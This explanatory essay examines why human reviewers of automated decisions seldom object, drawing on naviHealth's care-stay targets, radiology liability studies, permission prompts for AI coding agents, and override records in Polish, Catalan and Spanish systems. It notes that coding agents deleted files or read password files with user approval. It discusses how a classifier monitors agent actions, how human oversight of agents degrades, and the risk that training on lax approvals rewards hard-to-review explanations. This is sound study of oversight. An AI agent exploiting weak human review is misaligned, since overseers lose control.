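Former employees of naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, describe much heavier pressure. naviHealth manages nursing-home stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of the public health insurance for older Americans. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a new patient will need by comparing them with a database of six million earlier patients. A case manager, typically a nurse or therapist, follows the patient's progress and either supports a longer stay or refers the case to a company doctor, who can end payment. A case manager disagrees with the software by seeking more days than it projected.

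In 2023 stories listed on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported on internal naviHealth documents that limited how far case managers could disagree with the projected length of patients' stays. In 2022, naviHealth expected case managers to keep stays within 3 per cent of the projected days, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1 per cent. The target applied to the total across a manager's patients, so in 2023 a manager whose patients had 100 projected days between them was expected to keep the total under 101.

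One case manager in the STAT series had 27 patients. If nH Predict gave each of them 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and the allowance for exceeding it would be about four and a half days across all 27 patients, down from nearly fourteen under the previous year's target. A single five-day extension would exceed that allowance unless another patient went home early.

This pressure fits better under *c* than *F*, because *F* penalises only objections that prove mistaken. Extra days counted against the target whether or not the patient needed them, and former employees told STAT that they could be disciplined for missing it even when Medicare's rules justified the longer stay. A penalty that applies to right and wrong objections alike discourages objecting more. In the example with *d* at 0.2, moving the 5 units from *F* to *c* raises the threshold from 0.47 to 0.70. If *c* reached 10,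 the reviewer would never object, however sure she was.

A target of this kind also makes each objection worse for the reviewer than the one before. Staff said that when they repeatedly tried to extend stays, managers asked whether they needed retraining. Suppose that *c* starts at 2 and rises by 2 with every objection in a month, while the other numbers stay the same. The reviewer then needs to be 47 per cent confident to make her first objection, 60 per cent for her second and 87 per cent for her fourth. She never makes a fifth. A sensible reviewer saves her objections for the patients whose cases are easiest to prove, who may not be the patients in most danger.

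Even an appeal could push case managers towards the projected date. Appeals typically added several days to a stay, and the former employees said managers responded by asking what staff could have done to get the patient out on time. In the model, *L* makes reviewers more careful because they suffer when a wrong approval comes to light. Here the managers apparently treated the extra days as the failure and did not ask whether the original cut-off had been wrong.

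The evidence that anyone lost a job over this is weaker. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, told STAT that naviHealth dismissed her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed deadlines for filing documents, which she blamed on her caseload, so the target was at most one reason for her dismissal.

UnitedHealth says it does not give employees incentives to use the tool to deny care. A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the 1 per cent target used company-wide data and was one of several measures, and that supervisors did not judge anyone by it alone. However, STAT found the target in a document listing one case manager's 2023 goals, and a staff presentation tracked case managers' results against it each month. The target could therefore have affected their behaviour even if it was one of several measures.

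Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group maintains that only doctors deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the nH Predict software. Case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, may approve further care but may not refuse it. They use the software to plan discharge and help choose when to review a stay, although the company says they set the schedule by their own clinical judgement.

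This explains who signs a denial, but not what happens to a coordinator who keeps approving extra days. If coordinators can grant those days themselves, as UnitedHealth Group says, their incentives matter even more, because a patient whose coordinator approves never reaches the doctor who could refuse. About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays, while the company has about 122 medical directors in all.

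The lawsuit may produce better evidence. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents about the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. The judge considered changes in incentives and discipline after nH Predict was introduced directly relevant, but refused a request for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth staff. The same order cites a 2024 Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. We can't tell how much of that rise the staff targets caused, because the insurer took on a new contractor and new software together and bought the contractor a year later.

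The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In May, its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for class certification. The case was still going in late September, according to Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026). Potter also explains that the "90% error rate" people often attribute to the software comes from the complaint, and is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, so the figure is weak evidence of how accurate the other denials were.

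### How mock jurors judge a reviewer who overrules AI

A reviewer may fear making a mistaken objection even if her managers would tolerate it, because she may have to defend it in court. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes a 2025 experiment in which Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist sued for missing an abnormality on a scan. One group of 652 people read about a missed brain bleed, and another of 682 read about a missed cancer. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions of the story. The percentages below show how many thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care.

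| What the participant read about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In every version of the brain-bleed story, the radiologist missed the bleed. Participants blamed the radiologist more often when the AI had flagged it (72.9 per cent) than when the AI had missed it too (50.0 per cent). Agreeing with the AI gave no clear protection, since 56.3 per cent blamed the radiologist when no AI was used, and the difference between that and 50.0 per cent could easily be chance.

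That effect disappeared in the brain-bleed story when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, but the same information made much less difference in the cancer story. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein says this is because people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right, and sympathise more with the radiologist once they know the AI makes mistakes.

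AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports on the team's 2026 experiment, in which 282 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and again after seeing the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. About 75 per cent of participants (106 of 142) blamed the radiologist after the single read, compared with 53 per cent (74 of 140) after the double read. The second figure is close to the 56.3 per cent who blamed a radiologist working without AI in the earlier study.

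These results can't go straight into the model, with 72.9 as the penalty for a mistaken objection and 50.0 as the penalty for a mistaken approval, because they come from different decisions. When the AI flags a scan, the experiments show how jurors judge a radiologist who wrongly objects by overruling a correct flag. They don't show how jurors judge one who wrongly approves a false flag and sends a healthy patient for more tests. When the AI reports a normal scan, the experiments cover a radiologist who wrongly agrees, but not one who raises a false alarm.

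Both studies therefore concern only missed findings, and they assess the legal risk of disagreeing with the AI only when it flags an abnormality and the radiologist does not. They suggest that a radiologist worried about lawsuits should accept the AI's flags, but not necessarily everything it proposes. Baird, quoted in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, says that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients bear the worry and discomfort of follow-up tests. At naviHealth, the reported pressure was towards less care, but in both settings the reviewer avoids trouble by following the machine.

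The participants answered questions online about a short story, without sitting through a trial, hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. The researchers used hypothetical cases because most real malpractice cases settle out of court. They also measured the opinions of possible jurors, not the behaviour of radiologists, who may not know how jurors would see them. Still, because participants were randomly assigned, the AI's flag and the order of reading probably caused the differences in blame.

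### Objecting without authority or credit

Staff who review whole products face the same disadvantages when they disagree, but have fewer clear rules to support them. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Coworkers were usually friendly to these staff and their aims.

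But these ethics staff, like those whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, could seldom order a change, so they had to persuade others to act on each objection. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Ayesha, described needing engineers' help while taking care not to ask for it too often. Repeated requests use up goodwill, and reorganisations could wipe it out. An intern on one team had three different bosses in three months. Late objections were also more disruptive. Suggestions made during planning could shape a product's direction, but the same suggestions just before launch meant a scramble or a missed deadline.

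Ethics staff also had to meet a demanding standard of proof. The intern's job was to find evidence that slowing the spread of material on a platform would lose the company less money than leaving it alone. He never saw strong enough evidence while he was there. The default was to carry on, and nobody had to prove that this was safe. Like the Home Office's explanation box, this puts the work on the person who objects.

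Ethics workers also got little credit for being right. Companies judged their teams by measures such as revenue and monthly users, and preventing harm improved none of them. Part of this problem would remain even if rewards were fairer, because it is hard to prove that a warning prevented harm. If a company delays a product because of a reviewer's warning and the predicted harm does not occur, a sceptical manager can say that it never would have. Ahlawat and colleagues found in their interviews that ethics staff struggled to communicate speculative harms, and a reviewer gets no credit for a warning that nobody believes.

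Some of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed saw objecting as a personal risk. An interviewee they call Dave had started his company's AI ethics work and later left. He had realised that if a problem surfaced near a launch, he would have to tell the team to stop, with no protection if they resented it. Another said that calling loudly for more restraint was risky because the process had no place for it.

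The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get these 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The results could be skewed in either direction, since people with a grievance may be keener to talk and those with the most to lose may stay silent. Either way, the interviews cannot show how often companies punish objections.

Internal records could help fill that gap. UnitedHealth told the US District Court for the District of Minnesota that documents about its AI Review Board were irrelevant to the families' claims. The court disagreed in March 2026 and ordered the company to produce its documents on the board's oversight of nH Predict, including the names of the board's members. Those documents may show whether the board ever objected to the software and, if so, what happened next.

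### Why some reviewers object anyway

Many of naviHealth's staff spoke up, although the model, read literally, predicts that they would have kept quiet. In 2021, employees in at least two states recommended longer stays for seriously ill patients and complained in internal messages when the company's doctors cut off payment anyway. Some of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics. One employee had raised the same case twice. A supervisor admitted to staff that one of the doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", although naviHealth later told STAT that it knew of no such complaint. These employees, mostly nurses and therapists, had little to gain by objecting, but they thought that patients needed care.

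The model can make room for them with one more term. Let *m* be what it costs the reviewer, in her own conscience, to approve something wrong. The threshold becomes:

*p* > (*c* + *F*) ÷ (*dL* + *r* + *F* + *m*)

Unlike *L*, *m* does not depend on anyone tracing the mistake to her, because she knows what she signed. Conscience can therefore lead her to object even when wrong approvals are rarely detected. In the first example, wrong approvals come back only 2 per cent of the time and the reviewer never objects. If a wrong approval would end a sick patient's treatment and *m* is 20, the threshold drops from 1.17 to 0.27. If it would cost someone a small refund and *m* is 1, the threshold is exactly 1, and she still signs. On these numbers, an organisation that relies on its reviewers' sense of duty will hear about the grave errors and miss the minor ones, even if the minor ones are far more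 common.

Professional pride is a less dependable incentive to object. A reviewer who enjoys catching what others missed gets a private reward *r* from every correct objection. But if she prides herself on never being wrong, a false alarm embarrasses her more, so her *F* is larger and she may let a doubtful case through.

The personal consequences of speaking up also tend to fall on those who feel most obliged to do it. Ayesha, a woman of colour, told Ali and colleagues that people who treated AI ethics as a vocation had often faced discrimination themselves, and that she felt obliged to speak up when she saw something terrible happening. Many interviewees thought that such colleagues came under more pressure than others.

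The model gives a reviewer two choices, but she can also leave. Dave resigned, and naviHealth dismissed Lynch, who had come to see her work as making money for the company at patients' expense. Neither the journalists nor the researchers tracked who replaced them. But if people with strong consciences are the most likely to leave, then where objecting is hard, reviewing will gradually fall to staff who find it easier to sign.

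## Why mistaken approvals go unseen and what reviewers learn

The decision model treated *p*, the reviewer's own estimate of the chance of an error, as given. In practice, she bases it partly on how her earlier cases turned out, and she finds out much more about the results of her objections than of her approvals. When the loan reviewer sends a refusal back, a colleague reopens the file and soon tells her whether she was right. If she signs it, the applicant gets a letter and she usually hears nothing more, whether or not the refusal was right. A wrongly refused applicant may borrow elsewhere, assume the lender had a good reason, or complain months later to a department that never contacts the reviewer.

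### One-sided feedback

Computer scientists study the same problem in programs that learn from their own decisions. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) defines it as a setting in which the program receives the true answer only for the people it classifies as positive. This is traditionally called "apple tasting", because someone sorting apples finds out whether one is good by biting into it and learns nothing about those she throws away. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses the term "selective labels" for decisions where a rejection leaves no outcome to observe. Lending fits this description because refused applicants never get the chance to repay, so a lender checking its reviewer's work cannot look up which of them would have done so.

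Which mistakes stay hidden depends on what the software proposes. If the reviewer were approving loans the software recommended, bad approvals would eventually show up as missed payments, though perhaps years later and to someone else. AI coding agents, which write and run code for a developer and ask permission for some steps, produce both visible and hidden mistakes. A developer who lets an agent delete the wrong database will soon find out, but one who lets it read a file of passwords may never know, because that action can leave no trace in the finished code, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Only 20 per cent of the 203 developers they surveyed said they logged or audited what their agents did.

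### An invented year

Suppose the lender hires more staff, so that the loan reviewer now handles 50 refusals a day and has more than eight minutes for each. Over 220 working days she reviews 11,000 cases. If 1 per cent of them are wrong, 110 wrong refusals reach her, or one every two days. If she signs them all, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being traced back to her, she can expect to hear of about two mistakes in the year, with an 11 per cent chance of hearing of none. If she objected to all 110 instead, she would have to write 110 notes and explain 110 delays, each within days of the decision.

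The 2 per cent is invented, but the real figure could be lower where very few people appeal, as the complaint against UnitedHealth alleges.

Judging by the cases that come back to her, the software makes one mistake in every 5,000, when the real figure is one in 100. She can learn almost nothing from hearing no more about a case she approved. Suppose she thinks a refusal has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, signs it anyway and hears nothing. Correct refusals never come back, but neither do 98 per cent of wrong ones, so her estimate should fall only to 29.6 per cent. A reviewer who kept careful statistics would see this, but one who goes by how things have turned out will feel after each quiet week that her doubts were unfounded.

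When she objects, she learns the harsher lesson that most of her doubts are mistaken, even if she is good at the job. Suppose she spots half of the wrong refusals and doubts only 2 per cent of the correct ones. If she acts on every doubt, she will object correctly 55 times and wrongly 218 times, because correct refusals are so much more common. Colleagues will tell her that she was mistaken four times out of five. She would still have rescued 55 applicants, but she would probably look and feel like someone who raises false alarms.

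In the first weeks of the year, she might object to five refusals and learn that four were correct. The head of operations asks about the delays. The next time she has a doubt, it is late in the afternoon, so she signs, and nothing happens. Each time she signs despite a doubt, she is relieved to avoid writing a note and having a conversation. After a few months she has less reason to read the files closely, because she would not report a problem even if she spent eight minutes finding it. She has fewer doubts because she has stopped looking for problems. By then she approves out of habit, without weighing the consequences in each case.

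Wu and colleagues found that 70 per cent of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving coding agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported. Knowing of problems evidently did not make these developers careful, though it may not have caused the laxity either, since people who approve freely may notice more of what can go wrong.

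### Anthropic's trial of permission prompts

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has published the largest test so far of how people respond to a stream of approval requests from a coding agent. Its agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026, the company made an automated alternative, auto mode, the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. In auto mode, an AI classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the test as part of the case for the change.

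A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

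The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 per cent. It would have let through only 6 of the 143 commands that the testers blocked, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

People also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed the same.

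In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. The rejection of so many plans suggests that these users are not simply deferring to the machine. The contrast could be explained by how much information each kind of request gives. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval systems, finds that prompts for single commands give the least, often just the command on one line, while plans and previews of file changes give the most. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command without its effects. For example,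 the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for a better one, and plans may deserve rejection more often. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of developers said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction, compared with 34 per cent who said they did so because it was about to run a risky command.

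Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the product that contains the automated check. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version of the check did slightly worse, missing 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, compared with 11 per cent in the trial. Anthropic also says there that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The developer Simon Willison also drew attention to the missed 11 per cent, but agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that constantly asking people to click "OK" would not keep them safe. Even with a 17 per cent miss rate, the check would have stopped about six times as many commands as the testers did.

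The human figure may not apply in other settings. The testers were not working on their own projects and had none of their own files at risk, which probably made them less careful, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Evidence from real projects points the same way but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and the flagged sessions may not be typical.

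Answering a permission prompt also differs from holding a review post in an organisation. The testers had no manager counting their objections and no colleague whose work they would delay, and they could refuse with a keystroke. Their low catch rate therefore suggests that reviewers can fail without any of the pressure that naviHealth's staff described. However, a developer using a coding agent is checking work that she wants finished, whereas the loan reviewer gains nothing personally from a refusal.

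### Telling the causes apart

The loan reviewer learned to approve through the consequences of her decisions. People also miss errors for other reasons, which can produce the same approval rate but need different fixes.

| Cause | What happens to the reviewer | Change that should raise the catch rate if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Learned approval | She has found that objecting brings trouble and approving does not | Remove the effort and blame of objecting |
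| Automation bias | She trusts the machine's output despite signs that it is wrong | Have her reach her own answer before seeing the output |
| Fatigue | Long or repetitive work wears down her attention | Give her a rest |
| Rarity | She seldom meets an error, so she looks less hard or needs more evidence to report one | Make errors more common |

These causes can combine. A reviewer may trust the software too much partly because she has learned of so few of its mistakes, and a tired reviewer may be more inclined to accept its output without checking.

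Automation bias and the habit of clicking through are hard to separate in a permission prompt, because approving both follows the machine and gets rid of the interruption. They are easier to distinguish in medical alerts, where a doctor has to go against the machine to dismiss its warning. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the system's reminders about recommended care and almost none of its warnings about drug interactions and allergies. People who constantly followed machines would have accepted more. These clinicians seem to have been dismissing interruptions, although many of the warnings may have deserved to be dismissed.

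The same data link fatigue more to the number and repetition of reminders than to workload or long exposure. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and they accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But clinicians who saw more patients accepted as many as their colleagues did, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. The study compared clinicians and did not vary the reminders experimentally, so other differences between their practices could have contributed.

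Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that how closely they scrutinised agents varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may only be tired of being asked.

Psychologists have studied the effect of rare targets most closely in visual search, where people look for a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour on a scan. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches in which about half the images contained a target and searches in which at most 30 per cent did. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but on average their ability to tell targets from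 clutter did not change reliably. Earlier experiments had found that rarity alone could raise the share of missed targets from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent. The average shift towards answering that nothing is there may be smaller than the published studies suggest, because small studies reported the largest effects.

Feedback after every image was associated with a larger shift. This makes sense because, if only one bag in fifty contains a weapon, a screener who is told the right answer each time will mostly hear that the bag was safe. If the lender told its reviewer whether each refusal was correct, she would learn that 99 in 100 were and might demand still more evidence before objecting. Telling reviewers about their mistakes could therefore weaken a learned habit of approval but strengthen the effect of rarity. Silence may also do less damage than it appears to in the invented year,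 provided that the reviewer does not take it as confirmation.

Researchers can test whether rarity causes misses by making targets seem more common and changing nothing else. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. The students found more of the real targets, without raising more false alarms, when the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with known targets into 250 ordinary ones or inserted a block of 50 extra displays, half of which had targets. A later experiment suggested that the students improved because Ts seemed more common, and not because of the feedback alone. If planting known errors among real cases (*seeded cases*) improves a reviewer's catch rate while objecting remains just as troublesome, rarity is probably part of the reason she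 misses errors. The wrong kind of seeded case could hide this effect, because the students improved mainly on targets that resembled the planted ones.

Anthropic's trial cannot separate most of these causes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command and faced no penalty for approving it, so nobody could learn from the consequences of a wrong approval. During the session, testers could have learned that approving harmless commands kept the work moving, grown tired, or come to expect every prompt to be harmless. Any of these would produce the fall from 17 to 5 per cent.

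The decline could have occurred even if no individual tester got worse. Testers who clicked quickly would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more people who had never read the prompts. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. Randomising its timing, in sessions with a fixed number of prompts, would remove this problem. A short break before some of the late commands would show how much of the decline was due to fatigue.

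Testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands before they had sat through a long session, so the session itself explains only a small part of the failure. They may have brought a habit of approving commands from their daily work, cared little about a test environment or not understood the commands. Anthropic could check whether understanding was the problem by showing similar testers the same commands outside a coding session and asking whether they were dangerous. It did not report such a comparison, or how many harmless commands the testers rejected.

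People can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Those who reviewed each action individually approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions and stopped the other 60 per cent. Wrong actions were common and the session was short, so the result is consistent with both rarity and fatigue as reasons reviewers miss errors. The tasks and the kinds of error also differed from Anthropic's, which could partly explain the gap between 60 and 13.6 per cent.

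### Losing the skill to object

A reviewer can lose the ability to recognise errors, and rest or a kinder manager will not restore it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI agents gradually erodes this ability, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation. As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on, yet must still take over in the rare and difficult cases that the machine cannot handle.

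In her first year, an underwriter who becomes a loan reviewer might notice that a credit record looks out of date because she has assembled hundreds herself. Five years later, having assembled none since and with the format changed, she might judge a refusal by how well its explanation reads. Her successor may never have underwritten a loan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took similar shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

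Their article is a position paper, and much of the evidence it cites concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people whose job was to check its work. This evidence supports the claim that skills fade without practice better than the claim that reviewing itself does the harm. A doctor who treats patients four days a week and reviews insurance claims on the fifth should keep most of her judgement. An organisation could test for skill loss by giving reviewers some cases to decide with plenty of time and no suggestion from the software. A reviewer who does well on these but approves similar errors in her daily queue still has the skill and is failing for some other reason.

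Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise one step of a plan already under way, so she has to keep much more in mind. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up.

There is some evidence that reviewers adapt, though. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which summarises Anthropic's research on millions of interactions, reports that experienced users let the agent work without step-by-step approval more often than others did, but also interrupted it more often. They may have stopped reading routine prompts so that they could watch for signs of real trouble. This pattern does not fit simple disengagement, but the frequency of interruptions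 does not show whether they came at the right moments, as successful oversight requires.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor review could make the software worse. Developers often train AI systems on human reactions, including approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training can favour confident, simplified explanations, which are harder to review well. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened in a deployed agent.

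Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that these problems can develop for a long time before anything visibly goes wrong. Skill loss may be the hardest of them for a reviewer to notice in herself. Early in the invented year, the loan reviewer signed refusals she suspected were wrong, and a better manager might have persuaded her to send them back. A reviewer who has lost the skill has no such suspicions to report, and she can sign a wrong refusal believing that she agrees with it.

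## What approval and override records show

Two reviewers can approve the same share of cases but catch very different shares of the errors. Suppose software decides 10,000 cases and gets 300 wrong. Asha reviews all 10,000 and rejects exactly those 300. Tom reviews the same cases and rejects 300 at random. Both approve 97 per cent of the cases, but Tom catches only about nine errors, since about 3 per cent of the cases he rejects are wrong.

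Tom also does harm, because the software was right in the other 291 cases he rejects. If a rejection reverses the decision, he leaves 291 errors in place and creates 291 new ones. Ines, who approves everything without looking, does much better.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Catch rate | Share of overrides that were right | Wrong outcomes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 97% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
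| Tom | 97% | 3% | 3% | 582 |
| Ines | 100% | 0% | none made | 300 |

A manager who saw only the approval rates would think Asha and Tom equally good and worry about Ines.

The approval rate is still useful in one way, because nobody can stop more errors than she overrides. When the override rate is lower than the share of outputs that are wrong, it puts a ceiling on the catch rate:

highest possible catch rate = override rate ÷ error rate

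If the software is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the reviewer overrides 1 per cent, she catches at most a tenth of the errors, even if every override is correct. A very low override rate is therefore evidence of weak review when the error rate is known to be high. A high override rate does not by itself prove that review is careful, since a reviewer can also reject cases without examining them.

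### Job centres, prisons and police stations

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. People in the third profile could get very little. A caseworker interviewed each person, picked answers from fixed lists, then accepted or changed the profile the software calculated. *Poland*, an article by the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, cites early statistics in which staff changed just under 1 in 100 profiles. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) puts corrections below 4 per cent, citing *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022).

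Caseworkers rarely overrode the software, but this is weak evidence that they trusted it, because 44 per cent of job centres in the government's own evaluation called profiling useless in their daily work. AlgorithmWatch attributes the rarity of overrides mainly to a lack of time, and also to staff's fear of their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The software prompted caseworkers for a justification only when they changed a profile, much as the Home Office's IPIC tool does when officials reject a recommendation.

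The Polish figures also omit some disagreement. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, caseworkers sometimes steered the result through the answers they entered. A caseworker who expected the software to put someone in the third profile could enter a different answer, get the second profile and accept it, and the log would record agreement. Some recorded changes may not have been corrections, since GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that staff sometimes adjusted a profile to meet the unemployed person's expectations.

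Practice also varied between offices. In many, the computer's profile effectively determined the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment, so the national average may describe few actual job centres. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, attributes caseworkers' ability to oversee it to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, as well as to the mental shortcuts that earlier research had emphasised.

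Nobody could have calculated a catch rate for these caseworkers, because there was no correct profile to compare theirs with. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had tuned the formula to put 60 per cent of people in the second profile and 20 per cent in each of the others. It later quietly changed these targets to 70 and 15 per cent. The ministry had done no statistical analysis of what help people needed. A caseworker might have had good reasons to disagree with a profile, but she could not have shown that it was wrong.

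Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, holding that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, should have specified what data it used. The government withdrew the system in 2019.

Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate risks such as reoffending, and the estimates inform decisions about parole and temporary leave. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, about 750 people worked with the tool daily, including a hundred "validators" who checked its risk level against the information colleagues had entered. Jordi Camps, a senior official in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' decision matched the algorithm's in 95 per cent of cases, "if not more". This figure is his estimate, not a published count.

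RisCanvi is unusual in having a public error rate to compare with the estimate. An official report from 2014 found that 77 per cent of the prisoners who went on to reoffend had been rated medium or high risk, and 57 per cent of those who did not reoffend had been rated low risk. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82 per cent of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. These figures imply that about four ratings in ten were wrong, so validators who changed 5 per cent of ratings could have corrected at most about one error in eight.

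That calculation sets a harsh standard for the validators, because a medium rating is not a forecast that someone will reoffend, and no reviewer could have foreseen all of these outcomes. The Catalan prison department later adjusted the tool's cut-off points to reduce false alarms, so the 2014 error rate may not apply to the years Camps had in mind. By the time he spoke, RisCanvi was in its third version, and the department had published no data that would allow anyone to evaluate it.

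People who agree with a risk tool can also make better decisions than they would have made alone. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) tested a machine-learning version of a justice department's main risk tool on members of the public, students and professionals. They predicted more accurately who would return to prison when they had the algorithm's support.

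Spain's police have used VioGén since 2007 to assess the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more of it. An officer enters the woman's answers to a questionnaire, and the software gives a risk rating that helps determine her protection, from occasional checks to regular patrols. Officers can raise the rating by hand, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that a 2014 study found they kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases.

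*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, relies on the same study. At one point it says that 95 per cent of officers leave the score alone, which is a different finding from officers keeping 95 per cent of scores. The latter could mean that each officer changes one score in twenty, or that a few change many and the rest none. An organisation would respond differently to these two patterns, and it can distinguish them only if it counts overrides for each reviewer. Eticas also cites a suggestion that officers become less willing to question the score as their workload rises.

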